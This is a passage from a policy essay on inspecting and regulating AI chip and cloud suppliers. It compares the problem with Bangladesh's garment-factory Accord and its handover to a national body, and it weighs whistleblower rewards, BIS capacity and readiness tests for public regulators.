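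Malaysia's government has very little information so far. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's data-centre customers, partly to create records in a public registry. It is unclear how much of that information the public would see.

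Electricity figures give only a rough idea of which chips an operator has. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. An operator that reports its chips draw 7 megawatts could therefore have 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, and idle chips and cooling make the count even less certain. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. Without serial numbers, an operator could send restricted chips abroad and replace them with others, and its declared total would still look right.

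Confidentiality agreements also limit what operators disclose. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most operators have such agreements with their clients, and that a landlord that rents out only space and power may not know who uses the chips. He wants a secure, confidential reporting system. That seems right for customers' names, but the public could still see the total number of chips in the country.

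The United States will have better records of some of these shipments, because exporters must file monthly reports with BIS when they supply American-owned data centres there without a licence. Each report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction, according to Katten. BIS might not learn about a 2 March shipment until April, which is soon enough to plan an inspection but too late to stop the shipment. Outsiders will probably not see the reports, because American law generally keeps export licensing information confidential.

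Cloud providers have separate duties to report incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive requires them to warn national authorities within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally submit a final report a month later. The authorities can then inform the public if necessary. A 2022 American law requires similar 72-hour reports from critical infrastructure companies once the government's cybersecurity agency issues detailed rules. The agency planned to issue them in May 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models, but not their cloud providers, to report critical safety incidents.

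### Paying insiders to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay insiders who report illegal chip exports. The US Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The House of Representatives does not appear to have passed it by early December.

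Under the bill, someone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10–30% of the money collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Known terrorists and criminals could not claim rewards, and federal employees could not claim them for doing their jobs. Fines would pay for both the rewards and the programme.

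The bill would give informants confidentiality and bar employers from dismissing, harassing or discriminating against them for a lawful report. BIS would have 120 days after the bill became law to set up a secure website for reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

At the maximum civil fine, a $100 million sale could bring a $200 million penalty and a reward of $20–60 million for the informant. The senators cite reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. But BIS can share only what it collects, so if the smuggler was a shell company with $1 million in the bank, the informant would get at most $300,000 and might never work in the industry again.

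Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the fraud cases they studied in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Informants in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but the industry differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

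The same could happen to someone who reports chip smuggling, especially outside the United States. If a Malaysian employer retaliated against a technician in Johor, she would struggle to enforce an American ban on retaliation, so keeping her name secret would protect her better than a right to sue.

The bill also covers only export violations, so the same technician would get no reward for reporting that a customer was running dangerous tests on a network connected to the internet. A safety law would need its own reward programme. Since many safety breaches would not lead to large fines, that programme would have to pay fixed rewards from a levy.

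### Accountability against candour

Supporters of publication argue that when inspections are kept secret, nobody can catch a bad inspector. Gap inspected the That's It Sportswear factory shortly before a fire killed 29 workers there in December 2010. The Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan was certified just before its own fire. According to Claeson, Pakistan's labour ministry had been using such industry certificates to reduce its own inspections, so a private inspector's mistake could also weaken government oversight.

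A regulator can check inspectors' work without publishing their findings. It could send a second team to repeat some inspections, as the researchers in Gujarat did, or plant test faults and see who notices them. But a regulator may neglect these checks or want to protect a national champion, so it should publish how each inspection firm performed. Reporting that "Firm A missed 12 of 40 planted faults" would embarrass the firm without revealing the faults of any particular data centre.

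The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is harder to answer. Companies know about many flaws that an inspector would never find, and they have less reason to report them if doing so will bring bad press. Suppose a group of data centres has 100 serious flaws, and inspectors find a fifth of those that operators don't report. If operators confidentially report 50, the regulator learns about 60 in total. If they report only 10 because reports are published, the regulator learns about 28.

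Lawyers already advise caution even when reports go only to the government. The law firm Katten recommends that companies talk to a lawyer before telling BIS that they broke its older rule on renting chips to Chinese customers.

Aviation has found a good compromise between confidentiality and publication. Since 1976 American pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and publishes many of the reports so that others can learn from them. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reported them within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The 2022 American law on cyber incidents offers companies similar protection. It exempts their reports from freedom-of-information requests and prevents regulators from punishing a company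 based on its report alone.

AI suppliers should get the same treatment for flaws they report themselves and repair on time. If Delta had found its network flaw before the inspector did, its name could have stayed out of the public register until the repair deadline passed. Delta would still have had to warn affected customers at once, because they can't protect their models from a flaw they don't know about.

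## What happens when a national body takes over enforcement?

The brands and unions behind the Accord negotiated a second agreement in 2017 that included a plan to transfer factory inspections in Bangladesh from foreign engineers to a national regulator, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Signing the 2018 Accord* (2020). The regulator first had to show that it could do the job. Before it had done so, a factory owner's lawsuit forced a handover, and the work went instead to a private council on which factory owners hold a third of the seats.

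### The readiness test

The two global unions agreed on the conditions for a handover with the garment exporters' association, the BGMEA, in October 2017, as IndustriALL's *Process agreed to prepare for future handover of Bangladesh Accord* reports. The government's candidate was its Remediation Coordination Cell (RCC), which supervised factories outside the brands' programmes. A national regulator had to show that it could:

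- inspect factories competently
- get hazards repaired
- enforce the law against owners who refused
- publish how it was run and how repairs were going
- investigate workers' safety complaints and resolve them fairly

A committee of brands, unions, the BGMEA, the ILO and the government would review progress twice a year, according to Fibre2Fashion. The Accord could stay until the committee agreed that the regulator was ready. These conditions were sensible but had no published numerical thresholds, so the two sides could disagree about whether the inspectorate had "demonstrated proficiency".

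On 6 May 2018 the committee found that the regulator had not met the conditions. The BGMEA's president accepted this and thanked the Accord for its help, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord will continue until government is ready to take over*. The new agreement took effect on 1 June with more than 190 brands. It was to last three years, in six-month periods that would end when a national regulator was ready (Just Style).

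A year later, six years after Rana Plaza, the RCC was still far behind. Clean Clothes Campaign and its allies looked up 400 factories under government supervision and found that 346 had completed less than 20% of their repairs. Two had completed between 21% and 40%, and there was no information on the other 52. Factories under the Accord had completed 89% of their repairs. The campaigners wanted the Accord to stay, and the government's factories had no group of brands pressing them to repair, but such slow progress is still hard to excuse.

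### The factory owner's case

Mostafizur Rahman owned three factories in Chattogram that sold mostly to members of the Alliance, the Accord's rival. The Daily Star's *Accord's extension now more difficult* reports that the Alliance's engineers approved his repairs but the Accord's did not. The Accord's brands stopped buying from him. In another account, the Alliance had failed his factories and the national programme later passed them. In both accounts, he had one inspector's approval but lost customers because another refused it.

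Rahman had no contract with the Accord that he could sue on, so his company, Smart Jeans, petitioned the High Court. An earlier case had opened this route. The Supreme Court of Bangladesh's *Liberty Fashion Wears Limited Vs. Bangladesh Accord Foundation* (2019) records that in 2016 the High Court allowed a petition against the Accord from Liberty Fashion Wears, partly because that company had no other remedy.

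The Liberty case also shows that engineers can disagree about whether a building is safe. Tesco's consultants reported in 2013 that one building's floors could barely hold their own weight, and two British firms agreed with their calculations. Engineers from the BGMEA called the building safe. Bangladesh's leading engineering university thought the owner could use it with caution after minor strengthening.

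The Accord adopted the consultants' report without sending its own inspectors, although its agreement required at least one visit to each factory. It argued that a visit would have wasted money because the owner had not started the repairs. That may have been true, but the owner could tell a court that the Accord had ruined his business without seeing his factory.

In Rahman's case, the High Court gave its final judgment on 9 August 2018. It ordered the Accord to leave Bangladesh by 30 November and cancelled the notice instructing brands to stop doing business with his factories, according to The Financial Express' *HC asks Stitching BD Accord to leave country by Nov 30* (2018). Until then, the monitoring committee would make the final decision on any technical dispute that could lead to a factory losing its customers.

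The judges reasoned that the emergency Bangladesh faced in 2013 had justified letting a private foreign body do some of the state's work, but that the emergency was now over. They also held that the Accord's power to end contracts came from the national action plan for factory safety. The Accord therefore could not call a factory unsafe if the less strict national programme considered it safe.

The first argument is reasonable, since a country is entitled to inspect its own buildings. The second treats the legal minimum as a maximum, when a brand can normally insist on better fire doors than the law requires, just as it can insist on better stitching. But the Accord told some 200 brands to leave a factory together, and the Alliance's brands followed the Accord's findings. A factory owner facing the loss of that many buyers needs an independent appeal, and only the Accord's signatories could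 use its arbitration clause.

### From the order to leave to the RSC

The High Court's deadline passed while the case was on appeal. On 8 May 2019 the Accord and the BGMEA signed a memorandum that replaced the open-ended readiness test with a fixed date. The Appellate Division, the higher division of Bangladesh's Supreme Court, accepted the memorandum on 19 May.

Sources differ on how much longer the Accord could stay. The Daily Star's *Accord can stay for 281 days from May 8* gives 281 days, which would have ended in February 2020. The Accord's statement, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, specifies 281 *working* days, or about 13 months. Some later accounts say the Accord left in April 2020, but International Accord's own notice, *RSC* (2022), gives 1 June 2020, which fits the count of working days.

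The two sides also disagreed about what they had signed. The Accord said its work would continue as before. The BGMEA said the Accord now needed BGMEA approval to cut off a factory or finalise the repairs for a newly inspected one, and had to accept government inspections as equal to its own. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Bangladesh Accord continues to operate but its independence may be at risk* warned that under the BGMEA's reading the inspectors would no longer be independent.

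The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC) took over in June 2020. It is a not-for-profit company that had registered 12 days earlier, according to Just Style. The parties had a public regulator in mind in 2017, but the RSC is not one and has no power to prosecute. Factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the seats on its board. The RSC employs the inspectors itself and took on the Accord's staff in Dhaka.

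Unions had half the votes on the Accord's committee, but their share fell when the national body took over. Owners and brands can now outvote the unions on how strict an inspection should be, though owners and unions can outvote the brands, for instance on whether brands should pay more towards repairs.

### What moved and what stayed

In the handover, the Accord's inspections moved to the RSC, but the duties that gave them consequences stayed in a contract between brands and unions. The first half of the table is based on IndustriALL's *Accord transition agreement signed in Bangladesh*.

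| Task | Who is responsible since 2020 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting factories and checking repairs | RSC |
| Training workers and safety committees | RSC |
| Handling safety complaints | RSC, through a unit that is meant to work independently |
| Publishing reports and repair plans | RSC |
| Making suppliers accept inspections and finish repairs | Brands |
| Making repairs affordable | Brands |
| Leaving a factory that refuses | Brands |
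| Taking a brand to arbitration | Unions |

If the contract lapsed, the RSC could still send engineers to a factory, but no union could act against a brand that ignored their findings. The contract almost lapsed in 2021. The unions and brands had agreed in 2020 to negotiate a new binding agreement, but the brands tried to back out when talks began early the next year, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*. The 2018 agreement expired on 31 May 2021, and the two sides extended it for three months while they argued (The Financial Express).

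The International Accord followed on 1 September 2021. It kept the brands' duties on repairs and their cost, and added an optional, quicker form of arbitration, according to International Accord's *Agreement on new, expanded Accord* (2021). It also committed the signatories to expanding the agreement to other countries. Its successor took effect on 1 November 2023 for three years, with automatic renewal for three more, so brands should be bound until late 2029. But IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* (April 2026) describes the agreement as ending in 2026 and says the unions were preparing to renegotiate it.

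### How well the RSC works

Engineers made about 27,700 inspections between 2013 and spring 2018, counting one first inspection per factory. By April 2026 the total had passed 48,000, according to IndustriALL. If the two totals count the same things, the pace fell from roughly 5,500 inspections a year to 2,500. The pandemic and the smaller number of hazards left to check would explain some of the drop, and two of the later years were still under the Accord.

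The repair rates for December 2020 (93%) and 2026 (81%) are not comparable because the RSC has changed its counting method. The complaint figures are more encouraging. The programme had resolved 693 complaints by December 2020 and 1,831 by April 2026, and the monthly average rose from about 13 in the three years before December 2020 to about 18 afterwards. Workers evidently still use the system, but the counts do not show whether they trust it with serious complaints about their employer.

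Campaigners thought the handover was reckless. It took place in the first months of the pandemic, despite calls to postpone it, and they called the RSC "woefully unprepared" (Clean Clothes Campaign). They also worried about giving more influence to owners who had spent years resisting the Accord. The unions that signed the handover were more hopeful, because Bangladeshi unions would now help govern the programme directly. But by 2026 IndustriALL was asking for changes to make that governance "work effectively".

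Factory owners had long compared the Accord to a guest who tells the host to rebuild the house. Prentice and Wickramasingha (2025), in *Just transition in Bangladesh's readymade garment industry*, conclude that excluding manufacturers and the government weakened support for the Accord in Bangladesh. The brands wanted a programme that Bangladesh would tolerate, and in 2021 they also wanted fewer legal obligations for themselves.

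The owners were right that they needed a say, but the campaigners' worry is still reasonable, because an engineer who fails a factory now works for a company whose board includes factory owners. The best test would be for outside engineers to repeat a random sample of RSC inspections, as the researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

Foreign inspectors outside the Accord also faced legal risk. In October 2019, after a petition from another factory owner, the High Court suspended inspections by Nirapon, a body that North American buyers had set up after the Alliance closed. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, according to The Daily Star's *RMG Buyers' Alliance*.

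### Pakistan and the 300 brands

The brands and unions chose Pakistan as the second country in December 2022, and inspectors had visited 351 factories there by March 2026. Pakistan does not appear to have an equivalent of the RSC, so the Accord runs the programme through its own office. The Accord could therefore face the same complaint about foreign inspectors, although it has started training local engineers.

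By 9 September 2026, 300 brands from 26 countries had signed the International Accord, more than had signed any earlier version. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from over 2,000 factories in the two countries, according to International Accord (2026). Clean Clothes Campaign lists Walmart, Nike, IKEA and Amazon among the brands that have not signed. The handover did not drive brands away, and it may have made signing easier, since a brand no longer has to defend a foreign inspectorate that the host government wants to expel.

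### Which public bodies could supervise AI suppliers?

A private safety council for AI suppliers would probably face the same pressure to give way to a public body. Each existing candidate has part of what the job needs.

| Body | Power over suppliers | Staff | Technical access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Strong over chip exports, none over ordinary domestic sales | About 150 enforcement agents in 2024 | Company records, and visits abroad if the host country allows them | Part of the US Commerce Department |
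| EU AI Office | None directly over chip or cloud companies, strong over developers | More than 125 in 2025 | Can demand documents and test models | Part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff | Tests models when developers agree | Part of a government department |
| Illinois and California | Aimed at developers and auditors rather than suppliers | Mostly private auditors | Whatever a developer must show its auditor | Depends on who picks and pays the auditor |

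The EU AI Office has the best legal access to models. It can question a developer, bring in outside experts and ask for a model's source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But to find out how many chips a cloud provider had rented to that developer, the Office would have to ask the developer.

The UK institute, by contrast, has researchers who can recognise a dangerous model but no power to order anyone to stop selling chips to its developer. The researchers would be more useful as technical advisers to a regulator than as the regulator.

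Illinois's audit law and California's auditor registry could help supply inspectors. Buyers can use a registry to check who an auditor is, and people can use it to report a bad one. But a registry does not make an auditor's findings binding on Nvidia or Amazon, or stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor.

BIS is the only one of these bodies with real power over chip suppliers, but it is small for the task. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company had shipped about six million Blackwell processors, which makes about three million chips because each chip contains two. If a third of those chips went abroad, each BIS agent would be responsible for about 6,700 of them, along with machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else BIS controls.

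Grunewald proposed a rate that works out to 840 inspections a year per million chips. At that rate, BIS's present number of checks would cover only about 1.8 million chips, even if it checked nothing else. Congress raised BIS's budget to about $235 million for 2026, which should help, but new agents take time to train.

BIS is also not very independent. In December 2025 President Trump said the US government would take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China, which would give it a financial reason to approve them.

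### Suppliers in several countries

A data centre in Malaysia might have to satisfy BIS, Malaysian officials and a European customer's auditor. Accepting one another's inspections would save money, and the Accord and the Alliance agreed to do this for factories they shared. That arrangement led to Rahman's case, because the two programmes had not decided what to do when their engineers disagreed.

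Suppose two inspectors each pass 10% of dangerous sites and fail 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous site passes | Safe site fails |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 19% | 1% |
| The site needs both approvals | 1% | 19% |

Neither rule is good for both the public and the operator. Countries would do better to accept each other's measurements, such as the serial numbers in a building, and send disputed cases to a third inspector within a fixed time. Each country could also recheck a small random sample, so that one lenient inspectorate did not weaken enforcement everywhere.

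A conflict with national law is harder to solve. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets Chinese companies sue firms that help carry out foreign measures against them. A cloud company with offices in Shanghai could therefore face a penalty from BIS if it serves a Chinese customer and a lawsuit in China if it drops that customer.

The Bangladeshi courts could expel the Accord's inspectors and cancel their notice, but they could not make a Swedish company buy shirts. Similarly, Malaysia could shut out a foreign council's inspectors, but it could not force Nvidia to deliver more chips. But the chips already in Malaysia would stay there uninspected. An AI agreement should therefore get the host country's consent before the first inspection, and ideally involve local officials. The Accord gave factory owners a formal role only after six years of conflict.

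The most ambitious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put governments in charge from the start. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track new AI chips from production, find existing ones and monitor how their owners use them. The coalition would aim to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until they can do so safely.

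The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. An unmonitored group could therefore do small training runs without the required approval, but could hardly train a leading model.

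This is far stricter than any current rule. BIS's remote-access threshold is about 758 H100s, and the proposed ban would cover models that were already on the market in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also don't expect the United States and China to trust a common inspectorate. A technical body would coordinate the work, but each country could verify compliance independently. That avoids the question of whose approval counts, though they would do some of the work twice.

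### When is a public body ready?

The 2017 conditions in Bangladesh covered the right subjects but were too open to dispute. An agreement for AI suppliers could set a numerical threshold for each condition and add conditions on the national body's legal power and independence, which the 2017 list left out. The table applies a test of this kind to BIS, using suggested thresholds.

| Condition | Measure | BIS in late 2026 |
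|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can inspect, fine and stop every supplier in the agreement | No, because most sales inside the United States are outside its rules |
| Capacity | 840 inspections a year per million chips, for two years running | No, with about 1,500 checks for all goods |
| Accuracy | Finds 90% of the faults that testers plant | Unknown |
| Enforcement | Acts on 90% of missed deadlines within 30 days | Unknown, though its penalties are heavy enough |
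| Publication | Posts results and overdue repairs within 14 days | No, because licensing records are mostly confidential |
| Complaints | Opens an inquiry into credible reports within 60 days and protects informants | Not yet, because the bill that would require this has not passed the House |
| Independence | Earns nothing from the sales it approves, and explains any political override in writing | No |

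BIS could not replace the whole council, but it could take over checking chips abroad, which is close to what it already does. Even at ten times Grunewald's estimate, these inspections would cost about a tenth of BIS's budget. The council would have to keep responsibility for domestic sales and dangerous workloads until Congress gave an agency power over them.

Someone also has to decide whether the conditions are met. In Bangladesh, those judging readiness included a government that wanted the Accord gone and unions that wanted it to stay. Outside testers should run the accuracy trials, and a tied vote should go to an arbitrator. The handover should also be reversible. If BIS missed its inspection target for two half-years in a row, the council's inspectors would return. They could do so quickly only if the suppliers' contracts still gave them the right to enter.
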